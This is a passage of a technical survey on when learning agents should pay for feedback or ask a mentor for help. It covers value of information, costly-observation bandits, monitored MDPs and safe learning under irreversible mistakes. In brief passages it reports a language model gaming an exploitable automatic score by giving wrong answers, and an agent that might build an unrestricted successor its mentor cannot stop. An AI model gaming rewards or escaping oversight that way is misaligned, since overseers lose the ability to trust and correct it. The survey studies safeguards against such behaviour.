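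Laouar and colleagues prove a weak limit on the loss from ignoring observations. With κ = 0.01, γ = 0.95 and rewards of at most 1 per step, the limit is about 4 over a long run, while the highest possible total reward is 20. Their planner did much better than this might suggest, and beat all its rivals on three standard problems, one of which has about 1.5 million possible observations. Of the rival planners, one with a bonus for reducing uncertainty did worst on all three problems, probably because it chose observations unrelated to the reward. On two of them it did worse even than a planner that ignored observations.

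Heckerman and colleagues proposed a remedy for diagnosis that needs less computation. The system first applies the myopic rule. If no single test is worth its cost, it ranks the tests by their individual net values and considers the first two together, then the first three, and so on. If any of these groups is worth more than it costs, the system performs the top-ranked test and starts again with the result. With twenty tests, it values only twenty groups out of about a million possible ones.

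It also needs a quick way to value a large group. If the tests are independent given the true state, each result adds some amount to the logarithm of the odds. With many tests, the total roughly follows a bell curve, so the system can look up the chance that it will be large enough to change the decision. Suppose the assistant starts at 0.5 and can ask twenty colleagues who are each right 60% of the time. The bell curve gives a value of 1.07 for all twenty replies, and the exact value is 1.03. Asking them all is worthwhile only if each question costs less than about 0.05. The approximation fails for Ana and Ben, whose answers are not independent once we know whether the folder is wanted. Each answer on its own leaves the odds unchanged, so the method would wrongly conclude that the two together do too.

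A problem is *adaptively submodular* if the expected benefit of asking a particular question never increases as other answers come in. In such problems, if answers also never do harm on average, the myopic rule of always asking the most beneficial question next gets at least 63% (1 − 1/e) of the benefit of the best plan with the same number of questions. But the value of information is often not adaptively submodular. Ben's answer is worth 0 before Ana's and 5 after it, and in Howard's bidding example, learning the cost was worth twice as much to a company that already knew the rival's bid.

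### Expected Myopic Gain

*Expected Myopic Gain* (EMG), a method from Cohn and colleagues, looks ahead to later decisions but not to later questions. For every possible answer to a question, the agent works out the best policy it could follow from then on and compares it with its current policy, judging both by its new belief. The average difference over all the answers is the question's expected gain. The agent picks the question with the highest gain after subtracting the cost, and asks it if the result is positive. Since the gain includes all the later decisions, an agent using EMG would correctly ask about five folders at a cost of 20, but it would still ask neither Ana nor Ben.

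EMG is optimal when the agent can ask only one question, before leaving its current state, and must then follow a fixed policy. Cohn and colleagues tested the method on a grid of nine squares, in which the agent has to reach a goal worth 1 while avoiding squares with penalties of 2 and 10. In one version the agent doesn't know where its moves will take it, and in the other it doesn't know the rewards. The table shows how much one answer increased its total reward on average.

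| Question chosen | Unknown moves | Unknown rewards |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.38 | 0.85 |
| By EMG | 0.72 | 1.23 |
| Best single question in hindsight | 0.74 | 1.34 |
| Best question for each simulated world | 3.12 | 4.04 |

EMG came close to the best single question. No real agent could match the last row, because that requires knowing in advance which answer will be most useful.

EMG also did well when the agent could ask two questions, which violates the first condition. With unknown moves, choosing each question by EMG gave 1.17, compared with 1.25 for the best fixed pair. With unknown rewards, it beat the best fixed pair, 2.31 to 2.13, because it could choose the second question after hearing the first answer.

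EMG is less reliable for deciding whether a question is worth its cost. In a smaller test, it estimated a gain of 0.0212 from the agent's question. The actual gain was 0.0164 when the agent later received one other piece of information by chance, and 0.0121 when it received two. An agent that will get other information anyway should therefore accept a lower maximum query cost than EMG suggests.

Finally, the researchers let the agent choose when to ask its one question. They added a rule that if the agent would take the same next action whatever the answer, it should take that action and then reconsider whether to ask. With unknown moves, this raised the gain from 0.72 for asking at the start to 0.87, because the agent could wait to see which dangerous square it ended up near. Asking at a random time gave 0.75, slightly better than asking at the start. With unknown rewards the rule made no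 difference, because the agent needed the answer to decide which way to set off. The rule suits an operator who is always available at the same query cost, but the agent could miss its chance to ask if the operator is about to go home.

EMG still has to work out a new policy for every answer to every question it considers, which is slow if there are many questions. *Maximizing Expected Value of Information in Decision Problems* (Cohn, 2016) narrows the search. Suppose the agent can ask the user one question with at most k possible answers, and will then act without asking again. One of the best questions will always have the form "Which of these k plans do you prefer?" Any other question with k answers would lead the agent to at most k different plans, and it could do at least as well by asking the user to choose among those plans. The agent can therefore search for a good set of plans instead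 of a good question. If it can't ask the ideal question, perhaps because the plans are too complicated to describe, Cohn's method looks for a question it can ask that would help it make the same choice.

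## When should an agent that is still learning pay for feedback?

A learning agent doesn't know how good its actions are and must try them to find out. The simplest model of this is the *multi-armed bandit*, named after slot machines. In each of n rounds, the agent picks one of K actions, or "arms". Each arm gives a random reward with a fixed but unknown average. The agent has to divide its rounds between arms that have given high rewards so far and arms it knows little about. In an ordinary bandit, the agent sees every reward for free, so it learns from every round.

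In *active reinforcement learning*, the setting of Krueger and colleagues' clinical trial, the agent sees a reward only if it pays c. For example, a platform may have to decide instantly whether to block a message, and can find out whether it was right only by paying someone to review the case. Regret is now the reward lost by not always choosing the best arm plus the total cost of the queries.

### Why feedback with a price slows learning

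Suppose one of two arms gives Δ more reward per round than the other. Rewards are noisy, so the agent needs roughly 1/Δ² observations to tell which arm is better. In an ordinary bandit, each observation loses at most Δ, the reward given up by trying the worse arm. Finding the better arm therefore loses about Δ × 1/Δ² = 1/Δ, while picking one arm blindly loses up to nΔ over n rounds. The hardest case is when these two losses are equal, at Δ = 1/√n, and the regret is then about √n.

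If every observation costs c, finding the better arm costs about c/Δ², however similar the arms are. This equals nΔ when Δ = (c/n)^(1/3), and the regret is then about

n × (c/n)^(1/3) = c^(1/3) n^(2/3)

Ignoring constant factors, the worst-case regret over 10,000 rounds with c = 1 is about 464, compared with 100 in an ordinary bandit. If the run is 100 times longer, the first figure becomes about 22 times as large and the second 10 times as large.

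Krueger and colleagues took the exponent 2/3 from the general theory of games with incomplete feedback. Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues (2023), in *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations*, added the dependence on c and proved that no algorithm can improve on c^(1/3) n^(2/3) by more than a constant factor in the worst case. *A Simple and Adaptive Learning Rate for FTRL in Online Learning* (2024) covers a version in which the rewards need not have fixed averages, and the exponent is the same.

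A simple method achieves this rate. The agent runs an ordinary bandit algorithm, pays for the first m observations, and then buys no more. If the algorithm loses about A/√m per round after m observations, the total regret is at most about cm + nA/√m, which is smallest at m = (nA/2c)^(2/3). With A = 1 and 10,000 rounds, the agent should buy 292 observations if c is 1 and 73 if c is 8. So when the price rises eightfold, the agent should buy a quarter as many observations, and its regret doubles.

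### Ask first, then stop for good

In a bandit, the agent should make all its queries at the beginning. It learns nothing from a round without a query, so it starts the next round with the same belief and one fewer round in which to use an answer. If the agent skips a query in one round because it isn't worth the cost c, a query can't be worth c in the next round either.

Schur, Lago and Fiez (2026), in *The Price of Knowledge*, prove that no plan has a higher expected reward than the best plan that pays for feedback first and then repeats one action without paying. In any plan that mixes paid and unpaid rounds, the paid rounds can move to the front in their original order. The unpaid rounds revealed nothing, so this doesn't change the probabilities of the answers or of the choices that depend on them. The agent can then pick one of the plan's unpaid actions at random and repeat it until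 the end. The expected reward stays the same because a random draw from a list has the same average as the list. The proof assumes that the arms' average rewards stay fixed and that the agent knows how many rounds there are.

The hard part is deciding when to stop querying, and the two most popular bandit methods don't help. *Optimistic* methods rate each arm as highly as the evidence plausibly allows and pick the one with the highest rating. *Thompson sampling* draws one possible world at random from the agent's belief and picks the best arm in that world. Neither method would ever query, for the same reason that neither took the revealing action in Russo and Van Roy's example. In every possible world, pulling an arm and paying to see the reward is worse by c than pulling the same arm without paying.

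The myopic rule fails too, because a single reward rarely changes which arm looks best. An exact calculation is possible when every reward is 0 or 1, but with K arms and n rounds, the number of possible beliefs grows as n^(2K). Two arms and 10,000 rounds give 10^16 possible beliefs.

### The cost of changing one's mind

Krueger and colleagues therefore propose a shortcut, the *mind-changing cost heuristic* (MCCH), which considers a whole run of observations long enough to change the agent's choice. In each round, the agent first estimates how many queries in a row it would take for another arm to catch up with the current leader:

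m = 2 × [(T + 1) × Δ̂]², rounded up

Here T is the number of times the agent has seen the other arm's reward, and Δ̂ is how far that arm trails the leader. If there are several other arms, the agent computes the formula for each and uses the smallest result. The formula contains a square because chance fluctuations build up slowly. A random walk takes about d² steps to travel a distance d.

Next, the agent estimates L, the total reward it would expect to lose by committing to the leader for all the remaining rounds. It pays for an observation if

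c × m < α × L

where α is a number that the designer chooses. An ordinary bandit algorithm then decides which arm to pull. If the condition fails, the agent commits to the leader and never queries again.

Suppose the agent has seen the second-best arm's reward 19 times and that arm trails the best by 0.1. Then m = 2 × (20 × 0.1)² = 8. If committing now would lose 0.02 per round on average and 5,000 rounds remain, L is 100. If each query costs 2, changing its mind would cost about 16, so with α = 1 the agent should keep asking. If each query costs 50, changing its mind would cost 400, so the agent should commit.

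Krueger and colleagues tested the heuristic over 10,000 rounds with query costs of 2 and 50. Its rivals included one that approximated the value of several observations in a row, one that queried with probability 1/t in round t, and one that stopped querying once its bandit algorithm favoured a single arm. MCCH never quite beat the best rival, but it was more robust to changes in the query cost. The last two rivals ignore that cost, so they sometimes did badly. In a further test with six arms, MCCH did slightly better than a stopping time fixed in advance. It was also much less sensitive to α than the fixed rule was to the stopping time, which matters because a designer cannot tune either without knowing the arms.

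When Tucker and colleagues retested MCCH on pairs of arms, they found that it often committed to the wrong arm early. This did little harm when the arms were similar or the run was short. When the arms differed more or the run was longer, their own rule did better. Their rule requests an observation if doing so would lower an upper bound on the remaining regret by more than c.

Their rule can also take the agent's situation into account. They tested it on records from Yahoo!'s front page, where the agent chose one of 20 articles to suit each visitor. Even after paying for its labels, the agent did as well as a linear model that had seen all the data in advance for free.

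Query costs may also differ between actions. An expert needs much longer to check a legal argument than a short factual reply. If similar actions have similar rewards, the agent can learn about an action with a high query cost by querying similar actions with lower costs. Schur and colleagues give an algorithm that does this. In their simulations, its regret stayed almost constant as the highest query cost increased, while the regret of the other algorithms rose.

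### Rewards that are not worth buying

When actions lead from one state to another, the agent must also decide in which states to query. Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with the "long Y", a corridor that forks at the end. The agent's only real choice is at the fork. The rewards along the corridor may be large and very uncertain, but if they give no information about the rewards at the end, learning them can't change what the agent does. It should therefore query only the two states beyond the fork. Similarly, a chess program has no use for the value of the opening position, because every game starts there.

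One of the paper's algorithms estimates the value of knowing each reward and sets the number of times to query it to

N = k × E × VoI / c

where E is the number of episodes left and k controls how readily the agent asks. With k = 1 and 4,096 episodes left, a reward worth 0.05 per episode justifies about 20 queries at a cost of 10. A reward in the corridor has a value of zero and justifies none.

As expected, algorithms of this kind did better in the long Y than ones that queried every state equally often. In a chain of states with a reward only at the end, these algorithms queried too often, and simulating several fixed numbers of queries to find the best one worked better. When the query cost in the chain was high, never asking did remarkably well. Krueger and colleagues warn against treating these small tests as a rigorous comparison.

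The rule of asking first and then stopping does not carry over from bandits to this setting, because an agent that moves around without paying still learns where its actions lead. It may do best to explore for free until it knows which states it can choose between, and only then start paying for feedback on rewards.

An agent that learns from a fixed record of past behaviour faces a similar question when it can label only some of that record with rewards. Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, derive a bound on the resulting loss. Labels can reduce only the part of this bound that comes from uncertainty about rewards in the states the best policy would visit. The agent doesn't know the best policy, so their method looks for states whose rewards are uncertain and from which the agent can reach states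 that currently look valuable. With few labels, an agent using this method performed nearly as well as one that had them all.

The long Y shows a limit of this criterion. The best policy certainly passes through the corridor, so uncertainty there loosens the bound. An agent trying to tighten the bound could therefore use labels on the corridor, even though they would not improve its decisions.

### Rewards that nobody can see

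In active reinforcement learning, the agent can pay to see any reward it earns. In other settings, it may be unable to see some rewards, for example because a supervisor has gone home or a sensor covers only part of a building. A *monitored MDP* models this with a second process, the monitor, which determines which rewards the agent sees. The agent's actions can affect the monitor. Active reinforcement learning is the special case in which an "ask" action always reveals the reward.

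*Beyond Optimism* (2024) describes an agent that can press a button to switch monitoring on. While monitoring is on, the agent sees its rewards but incurs a penalty. The best policy is to walk to the rewarding square without pressing the button, so that the agent earns the reward without seeing it. But the agent must press the button at some point to find out where that square is.

An agent may never be able to observe some rewards. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) give the example of three paths. One leads to a snake, one to gold bars, and the third to either a snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold, but the agent can never observe which. Exploration can't settle this, so they define the best policy as the one that would do best if every unobservable reward were as low as possible. The agent therefore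 takes the gold, even if the third path leads to the chest. If no reward is ever observable, this principle offers little guidance. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls such cases hopeless, because any policy could be the best one.

The agent doesn't know at first which rewards are unobservable. An optimistic agent may search forever for a reward it has never seen, while a pessimistic one may give up on a reward it could have observed with more effort. Kazemipour and colleagues' algorithm is pessimistic when it seeks reward, but sets aside some episodes to try to observe rewards it hasn't seen. They prove that the time it needs grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, the first such guarantee for monitored MDPs. It also learned faster than the previous best algorithm in about four dozen tests.

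### Checking the steps or the outcome

An agent may be able to pay for feedback on parts of a task as well as on the final result. *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) compares the two kinds of feedback in tasks where the outcome depends on several hidden events. The agent can pay for an *audit*, which reveals one of these events during the task, or for a check of the outcome afterwards.

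The events combine like Ana's and Ben's possible name swaps, so knowing only one of them doesn't help predict the outcome. Each event is also only loosely correlated with an early clue that the agent must learn to remember. Suppose there are three events, each with a correlation of 0.6 with its clue. An audit then has a correlation of 0.6 with its own clue, while the outcome has a correlation of only 0.6³ = 0.216 with the three clues combined, and none with any smaller set. The number of labels needed grows roughly as the inverse square of the correlation, so outcome checks are about eight times less efficient than audits here. The difference grows quickly with more events. In one of Wang's tests with four events, learning from outcomes alone cost 87 times as much.

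In tests with neural networks, agents that bought audits had a regret of at most 0.07. Agents that learned only from outcomes had a regret of 0.25 to 0.32, no better than agents without any memory, even when they checked every outcome and spent five to six times as much. Audits can be worth buying during training even if the finished agent will never use one.

Outcome checks are still necessary if audits don't show whether a given combination of events is good or bad, but sometimes a few are enough. Wang also trained a language model on arithmetic using a free but exploitable automatic score. The model's accuracy fell from 82% to 32% because it learned to earn high scores with wrong answers. Properly checking 5% of the answers raised accuracy to 98%, the same as checking them all.

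### Asking a teacher what to do

Instead of buying rewards, the agent may be able to pay a teacher for advice on what to do. Vandenhof's *Asking for Help with a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* adds an action to every state of an MDP, which lets the agent consult a teacher at a fixed cost. The agent must then choose between trying something new, using what it knows, and asking. Vandenhof's algorithm, VOE/Q, makes this choice by estimating the value of information with a neural network. In a maze and in the Atari game Freeway, it beat other ways of deciding when to ask, and the agent earned more total reward with access to the teacher than it could by learning alone.

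An agent is sometimes better off waiting to ask for advice, even if the advice is free. *To Ask or Explore* (Sattarifard, 2024) studies a bandit in which the agent sees its own rewards and may ask an oracle about one arm, once. After a few rounds, one arm may have turned out to be hopeless, and the agent can save its only question for an arm it is still seriously considering. Waiting helps here because, unlike in active reinforcement learning, the agent learns from rounds in which it doesn't ask for feedback.

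*Shared Control with Black Box Agents using Oracle Queries* (Avraham and Mirsky, 2024) compares three rules for when a program should ask for help while operating a machine with a person whose plans it cannot see. Under the entropy rule, the program asks when the expected information gain is above a threshold. Under the utility rule, it asks when it is at most 95% confident in its own choice. Under the third rule, it learns from experience whether asking tends to be worthwhile. The table shows the results for a simulated lunar lander, in which a person chooses the engines and the program controls the fuel.

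| When the program asks | Failure rate | Queries per 200 steps | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 34% | 0 | 212 |
| Always, but only in training | 22% | 200 | 205 |
| Always | 0% | 200 | 213 |
| Entropy rule | 27% | 18 | 206 |
| Utility rule | 24% | 20 | 208 |
| Learned rule | 29% | 190 | 208 |

Avraham and Mirsky describe the three rules' failure rates as very similar to that of always asking, but these rates, 24% to 29%, are much closer to the 22% for asking only in training. The entropy and utility rules do reach these rates with about a tenth of the queries. Total reward hardly changed in any case. Always asking raised it by less than 1 over 200 queries, well within the noise, so judged by reward alone, these queries were worth almost nothing.

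The same study shows how a learner can go wrong by relying on its own confidence. In a task that required a particular sequence of actions, runs with the entropy rule ended with a failure rate of either 0% or 98.5%, because a program that had become confident in a wrong action stopped asking about it. The type of oracle mattered even more. In another task, the program had to accept one failure to succeed afterwards. Its failure rate was 49% when it never asked, 1% when it always asked a teacher who understood the whole system, and 99% when it always asked an expert who knew only the person's side of it. Good's theorem did not apply because the program followed the expert's suggestions instead of treating them as evidence.

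### How people use a costly oracle

*Information foraging with an oracle* (Gordon, Chierichetti and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people ask for help at the right times. Fifty-eight students, split between two experiments, played 80 rounds of an online game in which they moved around a map to collect up to five gems. They could see where the gems were and which values occurred, but not which gem had which value. An oracle would label every gem, sometimes wrongly, but calling it cut the number of gems a player could collect from five to three.

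If the gems lie at random and the oracle is accurate, a player who calls it first gets the three best gems, and one who never calls gets five average ones. Calling is therefore worthwhile when a few gems are worth much more than the rest. Sometimes it is best to pick up a gem before deciding whether to call. Suppose there are three gems worth 1 and one worth 5, and the player has three slots, one of which is used up if the player calls the oracle. Calling first gives 6, and never calling also gives 6 on average. A player who takes one gem and then calls the oracle only if that gem was worth 1 gets 6.25 on average.

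In the first experiment, the gems did lie at random. Players correctly avoided the oracle over 90% of the time when it was not worth its cost, but called it only about 56% of the time when it was. Players who called more often scored higher, with a correlation of 0.78. Even after wrongly deciding not to call, players said half the time that they would do the same again. They saw their score but not what they could have scored with the oracle, so they had little chance to learn from the mistake.

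In the second experiment, valuable gems lay close together, so players could find them by exploring. In some rounds, exploring and calling the oracle had about the same expected score, but the oracle made the score more predictable. Many players called it in these rounds, especially those who scored high on a questionnaire about intolerance of uncertainty. Gordon and colleagues conclude that people seek advice to reduce uncertainty as well as to increase their payoff. The evidence is modest, because only about 30 people took part and the direct correlation with questionnaire scores was weak (0.35, p = 0.06). Ordinary risk aversion would also explain the result, because a player who dislikes variable scores has a reason to call the oracle even if they don't mind uncertainty itself.

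## Can asking for help protect an agent from irreparable mistakes?

An agent that asks for feedback on its own actions still has to take those actions. In a bandit problem this is tolerable, because one bad pull loses little and the agent has thousands of rounds to make up for it. But a surgical robot, or a program with permission to delete a company's files, has to learn which actions are ruinous without trying them, and the obvious way is to ask somebody who already knows.

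### Heaven or Hell

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Heaven or Hell" problem in which an agent must choose between two actions. One leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step, and the other to a state that gives 0. The agent can never leave either state, and it has no way to tell beforehand which action is which.

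If the agent takes the first action with probability q, then over T steps it loses (1 − q)T on average when that action leads to Heaven, and qT when it leads to Hell. One of these losses is always at least T/2. A better learning algorithm can't help, because the agent learns nothing until it acts, and then it can't undo its choice. A mentor who knows which action leads to Heaven can prevent the loss by answering one question.

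Most learning theory rules out irreparable mistakes by assuming that the agent can get back from any state to any other, or that somebody resets it after each attempt. Some researchers instead judge an agent only by how well it does from its current state. By that standard, an agent stuck in a trap where every action is equally bad is doing perfectly. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, points out that algorithms built to learn under such standards in sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that an agent guaranteed to approach the best policy in any computable environment must eventually try every sequence of actions, including the ones that destroy it.

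An agent with a good model of the world may still miss a trap, meaning a state it cannot leave. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) considers planners that predict only the average outcome of each action. Two environments can have the same averages even though an action in one of them sometimes leads to a trap. Such a planner behaves the same way in both environments, so it must lose time in at least one.

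### Why count queries instead of pricing them?

In principle, the value of information covers these cases too. An agent that considers Heaven and Hell equally likely expects T/2 from acting blindly and T from asking first, so it should ask whenever the query cost is below T/2. But this calculation depends on a probability that is usually unknown. Over a million steps, the answer is worth 1,000 to an agent that thinks it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, 1 to an agent that thinks the chance is one in a million, and nothing to an agent that has never considered Hell.

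*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) applies the usual query-cost rule to tasks that an expert can take over, so the agent defers when its expected loss exceeds the expert's by more than the cost of the query. Deferring in time is more valuable when early errors can't be reversed. But the rule requires estimates of both losses, and an agent has little experience from which to estimate the chance of something that must never happen.

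Without a prior, theorists cannot compare expected losses, so they set two separate targets. The first is that regret, here the gap between the mentor's results and the agent's, should become negligible as the number of steps, T, grows. The second is that the share of steps on which the agent asks for help should shrink towards zero, which makes the number of queries *sublinear* in T. For example, √T queries are 10% of 100 steps but only 0.1% of a million. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues note that one could combine the two targets into a single score, but that it is unclear how to weigh them. Their theorems therefore show that an agent can become both safe and self-sufficient, but not whether any particular query is worth making.

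### Bayesian agents with a mentor

The earliest guarantees did use a prior. Kosoy studies an agent that can *delegate* any step to an adviser, who acts on its behalf while it watches. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the world works and how the adviser behaves, and one of them must be true. The adviser must never enter a trap, and in every state it must have at least a small chance of taking the best action.

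The agent works in intervals. At the start of each one, it draws a hypothesis at random from its belief and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser would sometimes take that action under every hypothesis it hasn't discarded. If so, the agent takes the action, which is safe because the adviser never enters traps. If not, it delegates, sees what the adviser does, and updates its belief. It discards hypotheses that have become very improbable. The Heaven or Hell problem has two hypotheses, and the adviser takes a different action under each. Neither action is safe under both, so the agent delegates once and then knows which hypothesis is true.

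Kosoy defines the horizon as 1/(1 − γ) steps, where γ is the discount factor. Regret grows as the horizon to the power 3/4, and the number of delegations as the horizon to the power 1/4. Ignoring other factors, an agent with a horizon of 10,000 steps would lose about 1,000 steps' worth of reward and delegate about 10 times. But the other factors are large. The regret bound also grows as the number of hypotheses to the power 3/2, so with 100 hypotheses it is uninformative until the horizon exceeds about a trillion steps.

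Kosoy's agent can end up performing much better than its adviser. In an ordinary bandit, where nothing is dangerous, an adviser who picks arms at random meets the conditions. Kosoy's agent still learns which arm is best, whereas an agent that always delegated to that adviser would never improve.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, drop the requirement that the list of hypotheses be finite. The list need only be countable and include the truth, and it can contain worlds whose rules depend on everything that has happened so far. Their agent selects world-models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds β. It then follows the policy whose worst case across those models is best. An agent with β = 0.95 is "95% pessimistic".

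Pessimism discourages the agent from trying anything new, so the mentor has to explore instead. At each step the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor from its beliefs, and works out how well that mentor would do in that world. If the mentor's result beats the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin, the agent asks the mentor to act. It also asks for help when every action has a worst case of zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of asking falls to zero.

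They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an event that has not happened before, unless the mentor causes it first. Suppose the event is "somebody empties the whole shared disk". The true world-model has a copy that matches it until this event and then gives zero reward forever. Until the event happens, no evidence can distinguish the two, so the agent's belief in the copy stays in the same proportion to its belief in the original. If β is high enough for the agent to take the copy into account, the worst case for emptying the disk is zero reward, so the agent will do something else or ask the mentor. The result is attractive because nobody has to describe the event to the agent in advance. It covers any event that a program with limited resources could recognise.

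The probability that this protection fails is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the prior probability of the copy. If w is 0.001, an agent with β = 0.95 has no guarantee, because the bound is 50, and lowering the bound to 1% requires β = 0.99999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, which raises the probability of the true model and its copies.

By the same argument, the agent also avoids causing good events that have never happened, because they have pessimistic copies too. In a blog post also called *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen says that a more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts acting, and that it is unclear how useful the agent would be at the required level of pessimism. *Safety cases for Pessimism* describes the extreme case, in which every action could plausibly end badly and the agent can't act. A mentor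 helps by demonstrating that some courses of action turn out fine. Cohen and Hutter's performance guarantees also hold only in the long run, with no bound on how long that takes, and the calculations are intractable except for very simple sets of models.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) gives a simpler design and a rate at which the agent learns. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a reward of −L, where L is large. Once the agent has consistently received good rewards, a novel scheme can improve them only a little and risks a reward of −L. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's predicted value falls to −1 or below. Mentors also take over at random, with probability 1/t^(1/3) at step t, so that the agent can learn from what they do.

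The agent's regret against the best of its mentors is of order T^(2/3+ε), for any ε above 0, and the random demonstrations take on the order of T^(2/3) log T steps. The agent never causes an event before a mentor does if L is at least 2^(K+C), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event and C is a constant. An event that takes 20 more bits to describe therefore requires an L about a million times as large. The exact agent is not computable. It may also build a successor without the same restrictions, which the mentor might be unable to stop.

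All these agents depend on a prior that gives enough weight to the danger. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests what happens when the prior doesn't, using a bandit in which one arm may be a trap. A Bayesian agent with the wrong prior about the risky arm failed, and Thompson sampling helped only slightly. An agent that prepared for a range of probabilities instead of settling on one avoided the failure, but its regret was substantially higher when the world was fairly safe.

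### Survival as a product

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) use no prior. At each step their agent sees an input, such as a description of a folder, and either acts or asks the mentor. The payoff of an action is the probability that it avoids catastrophe at this step, given that there has been none so far. The agent aims to maximise the *product* of its payoffs over all T steps, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run. It never observes a payoff, because in real life one sees whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

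The product makes the task much stricter than ordinary learning. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 mistakes in a million steps, and each has a 1% chance of being fatal. An error rate of 0.1% is excellent by the usual standard, but the agent's chance of surviving is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. Regret is the mentor's chance of surviving minus the agent's, and Plaut, Zhu and Russell want this *total* to approach zero as T grows. The agent knows T at the start and follows stricter rules when T is larger, so this goal doesn't imply that risk disappears as a run goes on.

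The agent also needs some way to apply the mentor's answers to inputs it has not asked about. Write m(x) for the mentor's action on input x, and μ(x, a) for the payoff of action a. The assumption of *local generalization* is that

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

The left side is the effect on safety of using the mentor's answer for x′ when the input is x. The right side is the distance between the two inputs times a constant L (unrelated to the L of the handcuffs). If L is 0.5 and the inputs are 0.1 apart, reusing the answer adds at most 0.05 to the chance of catastrophe.

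### Why a few queries may not be enough

Even with local generalization, a mentor who is always safe may not save an agent that asks too rarely. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that for any algorithm whose number of queries is sublinear in T, there are cases in which the mentor is certain to survive but the agent is almost certain not to, so regret approaches 1, the worst possible value.

To build such a case, they divide the inputs, which are numbers between 0 and 1, into f equal sections. In each section one of two actions is perfectly safe, and which one is safe doesn't depend on the other sections. The wrong action is slightly risky. Its risk is zero at the edges of the section and rises to L/(2f) in the middle, the most that local generalization permits. Because the risk returns to zero at each edge, the safe action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalization.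 The agent therefore learns nothing about the other sections from an answer in one.

Suppose T is 1,000,000, L is 1, and the agent asks 1,000 times. At least 9,000 of the 10,000 sections contain no query, so the agent has to guess in them, and it guesses wrong in about 4,500. Each section receives about 100 inputs, and a wrong action carries an average risk of 1/40,000, so the risks add up to 4,500 × 100/40,000 = 11.25. The chance of surviving is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

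The proof needs the number of sections to fall between the number of queries and T. With fewer sections than queries, the agent could ask about them all. With a million sections, one for each step, the agent would hardly ever have a relevant answer, but each wrong action would be nearly harmless. Even an agent that was wrong every time would survive with a probability of at least about e^(−1/2), or 61%. When the number of queries is sublinear in T, a suitable number of sections always exists.

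The result holds even if the agent knows L and sees every input in advance. But the mentor's policy in this construction is extremely irregular and becomes more so as T grows, so the result doesn't mean that asking is pointless. If the policy followed a learnable pattern, the agent could infer the answer in one section from answers in others.

### Ask at random, and ask when the input is unfamiliar

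The guarantee therefore requires that the mentor's policy belong to a known class of limited complexity. One measure of complexity is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs to which policies in the class can assign two actions in every possible combination. A finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs come from distributions that aren't too concentrated in any small region. If an adversary may choose each input exactly, the class must have a finite *Littlestone dimension*, a stricter measure that equals the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best learner. Ordinary online learning works under these same conditions. Plaut, Zhu and Russell conclude that if a policy is learnable when mistakes can't be catastrophic, it is also learnable when they can be, provided that the agent can ask for help.

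The algorithm adds one safeguard to the standard *Hedge* method. The agent keeps a finite set of candidate policies, each with a weight. At each step, it has a small fixed probability of asking the mentor. When it asks, it lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently from the mentor. Otherwise, it picks a policy with probability proportional to its weight and considers the action that policy proposes.

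As a safeguard, the agent checks its record of past queries before it acts. It looks for inputs on which the mentor took the action the agent is considering, and if none is close to the current input, it asks for help. Inputs on which the mentor did something else don't count. For example, if the mentor left a similar folder alone, that is no evidence that deleting this one is safe.

Hedge limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance check limits how much each can cost. Let n be the number of dimensions in which inputs vary, and let ε be a number that the designer chooses. Apart from logarithms and other factors, the agent makes about Tε mistakes. The distance check allows a gap of ε^(1/n), so each mistake adds at most Lε^(1/n) to the risk. The total risk is therefore of order Tε^(1+1/n). A smaller ε is safer but requires more queries, at least √(T/ε). Plaut, Zhu and Russell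 choose ε = T^(−2n/(2n+1)), which gives

regret of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) log T

queries of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2))

The query bound also contains a logarithm and a term that grows with the range of the inputs. The next table shows only the powers of T for a run of a million steps.

| Dimensions (n) | Queries | Share of steps | Regret before the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 10% | 0.01 |
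| 2 | 251,000 | 25% | 0.06 |
| 5 | 534,000 | 53% | 0.28 |
| 10 | 720,000 | 72% | 0.52 |

These figures show how the bounds grow and are not predictions for a real system. With ten dimensions, the agent asks on nearly three steps in four and still has no meaningful guarantee. The logarithm multiplies the last column by about 14, which puts the bound above 1, and a difference between two probabilities can't exceed 1 anyway. The run would have to last 10^42 steps to bring the power of T for ten dimensions down to 0.01.

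### From avoiding disaster to doing well

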